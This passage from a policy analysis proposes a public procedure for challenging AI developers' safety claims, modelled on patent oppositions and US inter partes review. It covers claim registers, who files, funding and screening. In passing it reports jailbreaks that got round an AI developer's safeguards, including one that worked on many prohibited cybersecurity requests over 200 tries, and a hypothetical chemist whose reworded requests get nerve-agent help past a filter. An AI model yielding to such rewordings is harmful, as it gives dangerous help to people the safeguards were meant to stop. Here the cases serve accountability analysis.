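Critics also argued that the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. One of the two ways to reach that level requires attacks on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston himself thought it unclear whether the flaws in the Hugging Face attack qualified. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models met the standard.

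In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and said it was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment tests and close monitoring as part of internal deployment. These changes affect later models and do not settle what the old rule required in February.

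### How patent law fixes the meaning first

Patent offices number each claim, so both sides argue about the same words. Article 84 of the European Patent Convention also requires claims to be clear and concise, and examiners check this before granting a patent. In the US, the Supreme Court held in 2014 that a skilled reader must be able to tell with reasonable certainty what a claim covers.

If the parties still disagree about what a claim means, the tribunal settles its meaning before deciding whether it is valid. Suppose the claim is for the cup with a valve that closes "when the cup tips over", and the valve in the old catalogue closes only when the cup is lying on its side. If "tips over" means falling onto its side, the catalogue shows the same invention and the claim is invalid. If it means tilting by 30 degrees, the catalogue shows something different, and the challenger needs another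 argument.

An IPR petitioner must state in its petition how it reads each contested claim. The US board then gives the words their ordinary meaning to a skilled person, in light of the patent's description and the record of its examination. In Europe, the Enlarged Board of Appeal ruled in June 2025 that the EPO must always consult the description and drawings when it interprets a claim to decide whether an invention is patentable.

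US courts can also hold patent owners to what they told the board. An owner who defends a patent against the catalogue by arguing for the 30-degree reading will struggle to sue a competitor whose valve closes only when the cup is flat. The same rule would have helped in the OpenAI dispute. If a tribunal had accepted OpenAI's reading in February, the company would have had to keep to it in July, when its agents had reportedly worked on their own for days. Critics would then have needed to ask only whether the safeguards were in place.

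### Why an AI procedure needs a clarity objection

Vague wording is not a ground for opposing a European patent, so an opponent has to recast the problem as one of the permitted grounds. This often works, because EPO boards have tended to read unclear terms broadly. A broad claim is more likely to cover earlier products, so vague drafting makes it easier to show that the invention was not new.

Vague AI claims, by contrast, are harder to refute. "Our safeguards are robust," for example, is consistent with almost any test result. An AI procedure that copied the European rule would therefore give the vaguest claims the most protection. The rule also depends on an examiner having checked clarity before grant, and nobody does that for a system card.

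In the US, a vague patent claim can survive a challenge. The Federal Circuit held in 2020 that the Patent Trial and Appeal Board may not cancel a claim in an inter partes review (IPR) for being unclear, and a petitioner's challenge can fail because nobody can work out what the claim covers.

An AI challenge procedure should therefore let a challenger object that a claim is too unclear to test. It also needs a rule for choosing between readings. A sensible rule is to adopt the meaning an informed outsider would most naturally have taken from the text when the developer published it. If two readings are equally natural, the decision-maker should prefer the one less favourable to the developer, because the developer chose the words. Courts similarly interpret ambiguous insurance policies against the insurer.

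A developer can publish a clarification of a claim, but the new wording should apply only to later models, even though this is hard on a developer that made an honest drafting mistake. OpenAI put its clarification in the system card for the model in dispute, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before releasing the model.

### Which statements to open to challenge

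The widest option is to allow challenges to every public statement, including blog posts, advertisements and interviews. Customers and ministers are more likely to come across these than to read a system card, and California's suit against OpenAI is largely about such general assurances. But a chief executive answering a journalist seldom names a model version or a test. The decision-maker would have to work out what was claimed in nearly every case, and the developer could plausibly say it had meant something else.

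A narrower option covers only system cards and safety frameworks, which developers draft with more care. These documents still mix test results with statements of belief. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card gives a score of 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and somebody could rerun that test. In the same card, OpenAI says it believes the risk from undiscovered "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably defeat the safeguards, is "sufficiently minimized", but it does not say how low the risk would have to be.

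Deciding which document counts as the framework is also a problem. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties, but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, and it does not contain the sentence at issue in February. According to Gallagher, Anthropic also has two documents, a detailed voluntary policy and a thinner one written for SB 53 that attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. If challengers could contest only the legally required document, they could not challenge many of the most specific promises.

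The third option is a claim register, a public list of a developer's claims that are open to challenge, each with fixed wording, scope, date and evidence. Both sides then know what the developer has claimed before any dispute begins. The weakness is that a developer would register the claims that are easiest to defend and leave out the rest.

Two additions would limit this. The regulator could list the subjects that every register must cover, such as each capability rating and each safeguard the developer relied on to justify a release. Outsiders could also nominate a sentence from any system card or framework, including a voluntary one. The developer would then have a fixed time, perhaps 14 days, to register the sentence in testable form or withdraw it publicly. The chemist could nominate the 99% figure without guessing what it meant. Developers might still publish less or write more vaguely,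 and how much they do so will depend partly on who carries the burden of proof.

A register with these additions is the best of the three options for a new procedure. It takes more work to set up, but the wording is fixed only once, before a dispute gives either side a reason to push for wording that favors it.

### What a register entry contains

Each entry needs eight fields: the exact wording, the model version, the threat, the threshold, the test conditions, the evidence, the date and the expiry. Several recent disputes arose because a developer had not specified one of them.

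The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. A quantitative threshold helps, but it can still leave room for dispute about which models it covers. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. An entry that named the models covered by the rule would have settled beforehand whether the limit applied.

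Google faced a dispute over whether its evaluations of one model covered a later version. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated its Deep Think reasoning mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later that it had also run additional ones. If the entry had included a version number, the old evaluations would have covered the new system only if Google had said so and explained why.

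Thresholds also have to allow for uncertain measurements, so the entry must specify whether the central estimate or another figure in the range counts. Suppose OpenAI had registered its reading of the February rule, with autonomy defined by "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half its attempts. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the evaluation group METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If the limit were four hours, the model would be under it on the central estimate and over it at the top of the range.

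The date field is useful only if the register keeps old versions of each claim. OpenAI promises to publish a log of material changes to its governance framework within 30 days of making them. If a register allowed the same delay, a challenger could spend a month preparing a case against a sentence the developer had already replaced, so new wording should take effect only when it is published.

### Rewriting the 99% claim

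The developer and the chemist could argue indefinitely about the claim "Our filters block at least 99% of requests for help with making a nerve agent," even though the number makes it look precise. Turning it into a claim they could test takes six steps.

1. **Name the product.** The developer states which model and which version of the filter it means, and whether the claim covers the public app, the interface for programmers or both. It can no longer answer the chemist by saying that she tested an old version.

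2. **Describe the threat.** A professor of chemistry and a curious teenager need different help. The developer chooses a person with a chemistry degree and no weapons training.

3. **Say which requests count.** If the claim covers only plain requests, the chemist's rewordings do not refute it, but readers can see how little it promises. Here the developer decides that half the test requests will be plain and half will disguise their purpose.

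4. **Define a block.** The model might refuse, or it might give an answer with errors that would stop the recipe from working. The developer counts a request as blocked unless at least two of three independent chemists judge that the reply gives usable help.

5. **Fix the number of attempts.** If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 200 times has about an 87% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^200). The difference matters in practice. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex that scored 77.8% on a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests when they allowed up to 200 tries, according to OpenAI. The developer limits its claim to single attempts.

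6. **Turn the percentage into a pass mark.** In a test of 2,000 requests, 20 usable answers would give exactly 99%, but the true rate could easily be lower. The developer sets the limit at 12. A filter whose true rate was only just 99% would do that well about 4% of the time, so a pass is reasonable evidence that the true rate is higher.

The finished entry, with invented names and dates, might look like this:

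| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "At least 99% of single requests for help with making a nerve agent, plain or disguised, get no usable help." |
| Model version | Model 4.2 with filter 7, in the public app and the programmers' interface |
| Threat | A person with a chemistry degree and no weapons training |
| Threshold | At most 12 of 2,000 requests get usable help |
| Test conditions | 1,000 plain and 1,000 disguised requests in English; one attempt each; two of three independent chemists must agree that help is usable |
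| Evidence | Test report, description of the request types, sealed copy of all requests and replies |
| Date | 1 March 2027 |
| Expiry | 1 September 2027, or earlier if the model or filter changes |

The chemist now knows what she would have to show. If her rate of one usable answer in five held for the 1,000 disguised requests in the test, about 200 would get usable help, well above the limit of 12. If the independent chemists found fatal errors in most of the answers she got, her challenge would fail.

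The six-month expiry matches OpenAI's existing practice of deciding at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. An expired entry should stay visible. Otherwise a developer could make a doubtful claim disappear by changing the filter slightly.

### Finding the weak link in a safety case

A safety case may combine dozens of claims, and a challenger with little money needs to know which one to attack. Safety engineers often set out such cases as claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim is at the top, with smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. The arguments are the reasons each lower item supports the one above.

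OpenAI did not publish its position on GPT-5.3-Codex in this form, but it would look roughly like this:

- **Main claim:** The framework did not require misalignment safeguards for this model.
  - **Claim A:** The framework requires them only for models that also have long-range autonomy.
    - *Evidence:* the wording of the framework.
  - **Claim B:** The model does not have long-range autonomy.
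    - *Argument:* a model with that ability would have shown it in the proxy tests.
    - *Evidence:* the test results and the judgment of OpenAI's experts.

A lawyer could challenge claim A using only the published text. An engineer who doubted the test results would have to rerun the tests or see the logs. Someone else might accept every score but challenge the reasoning, by arguing that short command-line tasks provide little evidence about an attack lasting several days. That challenge would take far fewer resources than new experiments.

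The layout must also show whether the developer's conclusion depends on all its claims or only some of them. OpenAI needed both A and B, so disproving either would have defeated its conclusion. But the framework also lists five kinds of argument that OpenAI might use to show that it has controlled the risk from a misaligned model, including the model's values, human oversight and restricted permissions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that an unspecified subset of these would suffice. A challenger could spend months disproving one argument, and OpenAI could then say it was relying on another. A developer should have to mark which claims its conclusion depends on, and keep to that choice during a challenge.

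In the chemist's case, the developer may have counted its test results correctly. She uses her reworded requests to dispute the argument that its test requests resemble those a determined person would send. If the developer never considered disguised requests, its safety case may not mention them, so the challenge form needs a space for naming a missing claim.

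## Deciding who may file, and predicting who will

Even when a claim's wording is fixed, someone must be willing to contest it. Both patent systems let almost anyone file a challenge, but most challengers are companies that stand to lose money if the patent survives. Similar rules would let the chemist file her nerve-agent challenge, but the patent record gives little reason to expect people in her position to do so unpaid.

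### Who opposes European patents

Opponents contested about 4% of European patents between 2008 and 2016, according to Mulder's *Improved opposition statistics in the EPO annual reports*. The rate was down to 2.1% in 2025, partly because the number of patents granted each year had grown. The rate also varies widely by field. For 2025, the EPO reports 8.5% in food and agriculture, 3.1% in health and 0.5% in digital technology.

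Medicines lead by number of oppositions, though not by rate, because several companies often oppose the same drug patent. The most contested patent in *EPO Patent Opposition Trend (2021-2026)*, an analysis by GreyB, which sells patent research, belonged to Novartis and had 23 opponents. The law firm Mewburn Ellis reports that patents on Novartis's heart drug Entresto and Boehringer Ingelheim's diabetes drug Jardiance drew the most oppositions in 2025. A single patent can keep every generic version of a drug off the market, so each generic manufacturer has a reason to pay for a challenge.

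The leading opponents are mostly direct competitors. GreyB lists the generic drug makers Teva and Sandoz, and two nicotine companies, Philip Morris and Nicoventures. Both nicotine companies are also among the most frequently opposed patent owners.

### Who petitions in the United States

American petitioners come from different industries. In fiscal year 2025, 67% of petitions concerned electrical and computer patents and only 7% concerned biotechnology and drugs, according to the USPTO. A few large technology companies file many of them. USPTO's *Study of high-volume filers and domestic university-related patentees in district court litigation* gives these totals for 2019 to 2024:

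| Petitioner | Petitions |
|---|---|
| Samsung Electronics | 525 |
| Apple | 456 |
| Google | 340 |
| Unified Patents | 138 |
| Microsoft | 134 |
| Intel | 132 |

*USPTO Hour* (Deshpande, Ankenbrand and colleagues, 2026), a presentation by the patent board's senior judges, reports that small businesses are not the main users of patent reviews. Samsung, Apple and Google together filed about one petition in six, and the top 20 petitioners filed 32%.

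Most petitioners are defending themselves in court. More than 80% of IPRs run alongside a lawsuit in which the petitioner also disputes the patent's validity. This figure comes from a patent office notice cited in *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB*, a briefing by C4IP, a group that favours patent owners. In the first nine months of 2025, Samsung, Apple, Amazon and Google were the four most frequent defendants in patent suits and the four most frequent petitioners, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2025).

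But a lawsuit does not always lead to a petition. The USPTO looked at 20 patent owners that sue unusually often and found only 7 petitions for every 100 lawsuits they filed. The figure was 83 for university-related patent owners. Lawsuits by the 20 owners ended in less than a year on average, so many defendants probably found it cheaper to settle than to fight. The median cost of taking an electrical or computer case through the board's hearing is $350,000, according to a lawyers' survey that C4IP cites.

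Unified Patents exists partly to fill this gap. Companies pay it membership fees, and it challenges patents held by firms that earn money from licences and lawsuits instead of products. A member that would not spend $350,000 on its own can share the cost with others.

Nonprofits rarely file, and none is among the top 20 petitioners. The best-known nonprofit petitioner is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that used public donations to challenge a patent on podcasting and won in 2015.

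### Why each rival waits for another to pay

When a challenger gets a patent revoked, every competitor can use the invention, including those that paid nothing toward the challenge. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Suppose a challenge costs $350,000 and is certain to succeed, and the patent costs each of ten rivals $200,000. Together they would save $2 million by removing the patent, but none would pay for the challenge alone.

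The problem remains even when a challenge would pay for itself. Suppose the patent costs each rival $700,000. A single rival would certainly file. With several, each would profit from filing but would profit more if another did it. In a standard model of this situation, the volunteer's dilemma, the rivals decide independently and each files with the same probability. The chance that at least one of them files is

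1 − (c/b)^(n/(n−1)),

where c is the cost of the challenge, b is the benefit to each rival and n, which must be at least two, is the number of rivals. With these figures, the chance is 75% for two rivals and about 54% for ten. More people would benefit from the challenge, yet it is less likely to happen.

Harhoff, von Graevenitz and Wagner (2014), in *Conflict Resolution, Public Goods and Patent Thickets*, looked for this effect in European data on patents applied for between 1980 and 2007. Opponents had contested 6.2% of the 1,044,292 patents with an observable outcome.

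To measure free-riding, they calculated how concentrated patent ownership was among each owner's rivals in the same field and year. The index is the sum of the squares of the rivals' shares, so it is 0.25 for four rivals with a quarter each and 0.01 for a hundred with 1% each. If free-riding matters, opposition should be more common where ownership is more concentrated, because each rival then keeps more of the benefit.

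They also measured patent thickets, fields in which companies hold overlapping patents that block one another. They counted "triples", groups of three companies in which each company held patents that limited what the other two could patent. A company in a thicket may leave a rival's weak patent alone because the rival could attack its patents in return.

The researchers then estimated how each measure related to the chance of opposition, controlling for the field, the year, the owner's size and signs of the patent's value. Relative to the average, the rate of opposition was 8.1% higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in concentration and 22.2% lower with a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of triples. The thicket effect was stronger for owners with large portfolios, who have more patents to retaliate with.

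The thicket result is better supported than the concentration result. Even before statistical adjustments, fields with denser thickets had fewer oppositions, with a correlation of −0.43. The unadjusted correlation between concentration and oppositions is −0.24, the opposite of what free-riding predicts, and the expected pattern appears only after the adjustments. The study was observational, so some other difference between fields could explain part of either result.

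Fear of retaliation may also help explain why digital patents attract few oppositions in Europe but many petitions in the United States. Firms that make no products filed 87.7% of American high-tech patent suits in the third quarter of 2026, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026). Because such a firm has no products, a company that challenges its patent need not fear a countersuit over them.

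AI developers resemble companies in a patent thicket. Each publishes claims about similar tests and safeguards, so a developer that challenged a rival's figures could expect a challenge to its own. The small number of leading developers should reduce free-riding among them, but the European evidence suggests that fear of retaliation could easily matter more.

### A right to file without a right to appeal

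A public-interest group has fewer reasons to fear retaliation, but American law can leave it without an appeal. In 2006 Consumer Watchdog, a California charity, asked the patent office to re-examine a Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) patent on human embryonic stem cells. It used inter partes reexamination, a procedure that IPR later replaced. The office allowed the group to file, but the board eventually upheld the patent.

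The group appealed to the Federal Circuit, which dismissed the case in June 2014 without deciding whether the board was right. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a party that appeals must show a concrete injury. Judge Rader (2014) wrote for the court that Consumer Watchdog had not shown one. The group argued that WARF's aggressive use of the patent burdened taxpayer-funded research in California. It did not claim to be a competitor or licensee of WARF, according to Justia's *Consumer Watchdog v. WI Alumni Research Found* (2014).

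The court left open whether estoppel, which stops a losing challenger from raising the same arguments again, could count as an injury in another case. The National Law Review predicted that the ruling would discourage public-interest groups from appealing.

The Federal Circuit later allowed the Electronic Frontier Foundation to defend its victory against a podcasting patent because the patent owner had brought the appeal. A group without a financial stake can therefore defend a win in that court but cannot appeal a loss. At the EPO, any party adversely affected by a decision can appeal, whatever its motive.

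The same limit would affect an AI procedure run by a US federal agency. A developer that lost could probably show harm to its business and appeal, while the chemist could not. Over time this could bias the rulings, since officials who dislike being overruled would run less risk of it by rejecting a challenge than by upholding one. An appeal panel inside the agency, open to both sides, would avoid most of the problem. A state procedure could also use state courts, which Article III does not bind.

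### Stand-ins and real parties in interest

The European Patent Office (EPO) lets a stand-in, or "straw man", oppose a patent for an unnamed client, which may want to hide its commercial plans or avoid retaliation. The most active opponent at the EPO from 2021 to 2026 was a company called Strawman Limited, according to GreyB. The EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal accepted straw-man oppositions in 1999, except where the stand-in is abusing the process, for instance by acting for the patent's owner.

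An IPR petition must name every real party in interest, but the patent office has enforced this rule unevenly. Under a 2020 board decision, judges could usually let a case go ahead without settling a dispute about unnamed parties. Squires, the office's director, ended that decision's status as binding precedent in September 2025 and restored a stricter precedent a month later. In his memorandum *Precedential designation of Corning Optical Communications RF, LLC v. PPC Broadband Inc*, Squires (2025) accepted that the real parties are often hard to determine, but argued that the statute requires their names anyway and that hostile governments could otherwise attack American patents through front companies.

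The office applied the stricter rule several times in early 2026:

- In January, Squires refused petitions from the Chinese chipmaker Yangtze Memory because it had not made its ownership clear.
- In February, the office withdrew two more lenient precedents. A petitioner that corrects its list of parties now gets a new filing date, as IPWatchdog's *USPTO De-Designates Two PTAB Decisions on RPIs in Light of Corning Optical* (2026) explains, and this can put it past the one-year deadline for companies facing a lawsuit.
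- In March, Squires ruled that a foreign government can be neither a petitioner nor a real party in interest.

The office has even dismissed a case after a final written decision because the petitioner had left out a party, although Deshpande and colleagues say this is rare. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to consider whether patent owners have a right to insist on full disclosure (McDermott 2026, *SCOTUS Declines Case on Right of Patent Owners to Identify RPIs*). A later director could therefore try to relax enforcement again.

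Challengers who want to stay anonymous can still request ex parte reexamination, in which the office re-examines a patent with little further involvement from the requester. In the third quarter of 2026, 18% of requests did not identify the requester, up from 6% in the first half of the year, according to Unified Patents. Reexamination has grown mainly because the office was refusing more IPR petitions, so the stricter naming rule may explain only a small part of that growth.

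Disclosure is also awkward for member-funded challengers. In 2018 the Federal Circuit told the board to reconsider whether RPX, a company similar to Unified Patents, had filed on behalf of one of its paying clients. The board later found that it had, and ended the cases because the client had missed its own filing deadline.

For AI claims, the best rule lies between the two systems. Every challenger should tell the decision-maker who is paying for and directing the challenge. This would expose a developer that arranged a weak challenge to its own claim to win a favourable ruling. The developer should learn the names before it hands over confidential test logs, since the chemist's backer might be a competitor. The decision-maker should publish the names of companies and funders with the ruling, but could withhold the name of a researcher or employee who has good reason to fear retaliation.

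If a challenger fails to disclose a backer, the decision-maker should penalize the challenger but let a sound ruling stand. Who paid for a test doesn't change whether a filter blocks 99% of requests. Banning foreign governments from filing would also be a mistake, because it would exclude the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers have already found ways around an American developer's safeguards.

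### Paying challengers

Suppose the chemist's challenge costs $20,000 in expert time and laboratory work, and she has a 60% chance of winning a corrected sentence and nothing more.

**Cost awards** make the loser pay some or all of the winner's costs. If the developer reimburses the chemist only when she wins, she still has a 40% chance of losing $20,000, which is an expected loss of $8,000. If she also has to pay the developer's costs when she loses, she would be unwise to file. A one-way rule is better for her. In American civil rights cases, a successful plaintiff can usually recover legal fees, while a successful defendant can recover them only if the claim was frivolous or groundless.

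California's utilities regulator has a closer model. Consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to one of its decisions, and would otherwise struggle to afford the work, can recover reasonable lawyers' and experts' fees from the utility. This suits people who have useful evidence but no financial stake, though they must pay for the work first and wait to be reimbursed.

**Bounties** reward successful challenges. The chemist would need about $13,300 on top of her costs to break even, because a 60% chance of that sum equals her expected loss of $8,000. Patent challengers already use bounties to find evidence. In 2017 Cloudflare, an internet company, offered $50,000 for documents that would help invalidate patents held by a firm that had sued it. Bounties tend to attract people to the claims easiest to disprove, which may not be the most important ones. They also encourage filing purely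 for profit, which "Preventing strategic abuse" covers.

Public funding can pay for a challenge whatever its result. Harhoff and colleagues suggest that an independent ombudsman, acting in the public interest, might challenge patents that private companies leave alone. An AI ombudsman could look for important claims that nobody has contested. However, a government that wanted good relations with developers could cut the ombudsman's budget or appoint someone who rarely filed challenges.

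**Temporary exclusivity** addresses free-riding most directly. Under a 1984 US law, the first generic drug maker to seek approval while arguing that the brand's patent is invalid, or that its own product does not infringe the patent, can earn 180 days in which regulators approve no later generic applicant. This gives the challenger a period of higher profits that it does not share with companies that waited.

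This reward has led some brand owners to pay the first challenger to drop its case and delay its product, which could keep later generics off the market too. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such deals can violate competition law. An AI procedure has no market to reserve for a challenger, but it could pay only the first person to file a successful challenge. That would discourage waiting, though it might encourage people to file before finishing their tests.

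A reasonable scheme would reimburse a challenger's costs, up to a cap, once the decision-maker admits the challenge, even if it later fails, and add a modest payment if it succeeds. A levy on large developers could fund this, so that no developer pays its own challenger directly. Rivals and other companies with a commercial interest would not need the money and should not get it. How well the scheme works depends on the admission test, because with a weak test it would pay people for poor challenges.

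### Who would challenge AI claims

| Possible challenger | Motive | Means | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Win customers from a competitor | Expert staff, computing power, its own tests | Retaliation against its own claims |
| Researcher | Publication and reputation | Skill in testing the released model | Cost, and fear of losing access to the model |
| Advocacy group | Hold a developer to its promises | Close reading of frameworks, publicity | Few technical staff and limited money |
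| Business customer | A product that works as described | Records of how the model performs in use | Dependence on the supplier |
| Insurer | Set premiums that match the risk | Questions it can ask before offering cover | Can raise the price or refuse cover instead |
| Investor | Value the company correctly, or profit from a fall in its shares | Money to hire experts | Can sell its shares instead |

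Rivals are the best equipped to challenge a claim. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for unsafe behaviour and published the results, which shows that such companies can examine a competitor's product in detail. They did this by agreement, but the two nicotine companies show that rivals sometimes fight openly when each expects to gain enough from winning. AI developers may do the same over a capability claim that decides a large contract, but are less likely to over a claim about catastrophic risk that few customers read.

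Insurers and investors have money at stake, but they can act on their doubts privately. An insurer that discovers a false safeguard figure can charge more, and it may prefer that its competitors not find out. A customer can switch suppliers. In each case the public record stays wrong, even though someone had good evidence of the error and acted on it.

Researchers and advocacy groups are therefore likely to bring many of the challenges that matter most for safety, if someone pays their costs. Each is suited to different claims. The Midas Project built its complaint against OpenAI largely from published documents, so a small group can challenge compliance claims. Challenging capability and safeguard claims takes people like the chemist, who can run tests. Claims about overall risk may go unchallenged because they are expensive to contest and hard to disprove, so an ombudsman would be most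 useful there.

### Open filing or a standing requirement

A designer could limit challenges to people whom a false claim has harmed. Such a standing requirement would reduce the number of cases and exclude people who only want attention. From 2012 to 2020, the United States had a similar requirement for a special review of some patents on financial business methods. A company could request the review only if the patent's owner had sued it or accused it of infringement.

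For AI safety claims, this test would exclude many of the best-informed challengers. The chemist has suffered no loss, and a claim about preventing a catastrophe may harm nobody until the catastrophe happens. A business customer might have standing but know much less about nerve agents.

The patent systems also provide little evidence that open filing will flood an office with cases. Anyone can oppose a European patent, yet about 98% go unopposed. This is only partly reassuring, because a patent case usually requires specialist work. A well-known AI company attracts many critics, and AI tools now make it easy to draft a plausible challenge.

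Open filing is still the better choice, because a standing requirement would exclude strong challenges before anyone read them, and the decision-maker can reject weak ones after review. The procedure should bar only the developer and anyone acting for it. A challenger would have to identify a registered claim, submit evidence against it and disclose who is backing the challenge, but would not have to prove a personal loss.

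## Screening challenges and choosing who decides them

If almost anyone may file a challenge, some will be weak, and somebody has to decide which deserve a full review. The European and American patent offices screen challenges very differently. In the United States, the share of challenges that passed screening fell by almost half between 2024 and 2026, although Congress had not changed the law.

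### Formal checks and predictions of success

The European Patent Office (EPO) checks only form, fee and deadline, and then hears every opposition that passes, however unlikely it seems to succeed. Unusual arguments therefore get a hearing, but patent owners must also answer hopeless ones.

The US patent office asks whether the petitioner has a "reasonable likelihood" of winning on at least one claim before it allows a trial in an inter partes review (IPR). The office treats this as a slightly easier test than "more likely than not".

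The law bars the office's Director from instituting a review in some circumstances but never requires the Director to institute one. The Director can therefore reject a petition that passes the test, for instance because a court is about to decide the same question. Patent lawyers call this a discretionary denial.

### How the American gate narrowed

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) agreed to review about two-thirds of petitions challenging patents in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. The rate fell to 50% in 2025 and 38% in the nine months to June 2026, according to the USPTO. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* reports that the monthly rate fell from about 65% in October 2024 to about 37% in February 2026.

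Discretionary refusals explain most of the fall. In the nine months to June 2026, the office refused 407 of 681 petitions on discretionary grounds and 102 on the merits or for other reasons, so four out of five refusals did not depend on whether the petitioner was likely to win. Of the petitions that reached a decision on the merits, 75% passed.

Filings also fell. Including post-grant reviews, the office received 135 petitions in December 2024 but only 51 in the first three months of 2026 (Kass, 2026, *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*). Filings averaged about 44 a month over the nine months to June, about a third of the December 2024 figure.

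By September 2026, the Director was refusing only 15% of petitions on discretionary grounds, down from about 60% in June 2025. Squires and Duffy credit petitioners with adapting to the office's criteria. Petitioners who expected a refusal may also have stopped filing, which the statistics would not show. An AI regulator that tracked only its admission rate could likewise think its procedure was working well when it had deterred challengers.

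### The "settled expectations" ground

Cambridge Industries learned how quickly discretionary criteria can change. Applied Optoelectronics had sued it over patents on optical modules, and in January 2025 Cambridge filed five IPR petitions. Under its guidance at the time, the office would not refuse a petition because of a parallel lawsuit if the petitioner promised not to raise overlapping arguments in court, and Cambridge made that promise.

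The office withdrew the guidance in February, and in June it refused two of the petitions because the patents had been in force for nine and seven years, which gave their owner "settled expectations" (*In re Cambridge Industries USA Inc*, Federal Circuit, 2025).

Coke Morgan Stewart, then the acting Director, had first used this ground earlier that month to refuse five petitions by iRhythm against Welch Allyn's patents. She did so even though many of the usual factors favoured a review, according to Morgan Lewis' *Meet the New Discretionary Denial Factor on the PTAB Block* (2025). Stewart set no fixed age limit, but said expectations generally become more settled the longer a patent has been in force.

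In practice, the limit was about six years. *Data Undermines USPTO's 'Settled Expectations' Doctrine* (DeFosse, Smith and Kasai, 2025) examined 113 decisions from June and July 2025 that mentioned settled expectations. In 71 of them the patent was at least six years old, and the office refused the petition in 64 of those. It made exceptions where, for example, the owner had let the patent lapse or an examiner had made a serious mistake.

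The argument for this ground is that people build on old patents. A small company may fail and still sell or license its patent, and C4IP argues that investors count on this. A patent that anyone can attack years later is worth less to them.

Critics object that the rule protects old patents that would not survive a review. DeFosse and colleagues found that 2,269 petitions against patents at least six years old had reached a final decision since 2012, and that the board cancelled at least one claim in 82% of them. The rate was about the same for newer patents. The data therefore do not show that older patents are weaker, nor do they support the idea that age makes a patent sound. They are also weak evidence about old patents in general, because they cover only patents that somebody chose to challenge and whose challenges had passed the initial screening.

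Another objection is that a company often has no reason to contest a patent until its owner sues. Kathi Vidal, a former Director, criticised the iRhythm decision, arguing that nobody can know which patents will lead to a dispute years later, and Thomas Krause, the office's former solicitor, called the ruling "pure insanity", according to MLex. Cambridge also pointed to five provisions of patent law that it said should guide institution decisions, and noted that none deals with how long a patent has been in force.

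For AI safety claims, the reliance argument favours the challenger. If hospitals and ministries have relied on the 99% figure for a year, an error in it matters more than it did on the day of publication. A procedure for these claims should therefore never refuse a challenge because the claim is old.

### One official in charge of the gate

John Squires became Director in September 2025, and a month later he took over every decision on whether to institute a case. Until then, a panel of judges made that decision and then conducted the trial, as Carrano, Edwards and colleagues (2026) explain in *PTAB Announces New Institution Policy, and Proposes Rule Barring Parallel Challenges*.

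Squires gave his reasons in the USPTO's *An Open Letter From America's Innovation Agency* (2025). When judges decide which cases their own court will hear, the court can appear to be "filling its own docket", because the judges' workload and performance measures depend on the number of trials. He conceded that this suspicion might be unfounded. He also noted that after Stewart split the decision in two, judges had at one point instituted more than 95% of the cases that passed her discretionary review, and he suspected that they read her referral as a signal to institute. Finally, Congress had given the power to institute cases to the Director, a presidential appointee who can answer for its use.

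Workload was also a reason for the screening. The judges who hear challenges also decide appeals against examiners' rejections of patent applications, and Stewart wanted to protect time for those appeals. The average wait for an appeal fell from 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine in April 2026. Stacey White, one of the board's senior judges, credited sustained effort and disciplined case management, so it is unclear how much the refusals contributed.

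Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, replied that the board reaches much the same results as a full trial, faster and for less than 20% of the cost. The Daily Journal's *New PTO rules curtail inter partes review, alter patent litigation balance* (2026) quotes him calling the new policy "a disaster for almost everyone involved". Lewis Hudnell, a lawyer who represents both sides, expected small and mid-sized companies to settle more often. If he is right, some invalid patents will now earn settlements that a review would have prevented.

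Central control also led to less explanation of decisions. In his first notice, on 31 October 2025, Squires refused thirteen petitions without giving details, according to Finnegan. Mondaq's *The New Director Institution Process* notes that at least three judges advised him on each case, but that the office was unlikely to disclose their names. He wrote full decisions mainly for new or important issues.

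In March 2026, Squires added criteria unrelated to the quality of a challenge. According to Morgan Lewis' *From Stewart to Squires* (2026), the office would now consider, among other things, how much of the disputed products' manufacturing took place in the United States. That may be sensible industrial policy, but where a product is made has no bearing on whether a patent is valid.

Decisions to accept a challenge also stopped being final. Kass reports that by May 2026, Squires had reversed himself in 24 cases he had first let through to a merits review. In at least 22 such refusals, he cited a precedent he had set in November 2025, which requires petitioners to explain why they interpret a patent differently before the board and in court. In another case, he found the challenger's expert unreliable and cancelled the decision to open the trial after the challenger had already won, so the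 challenger paid for a whole trial and got no ruling.

### Why the courts did not intervene

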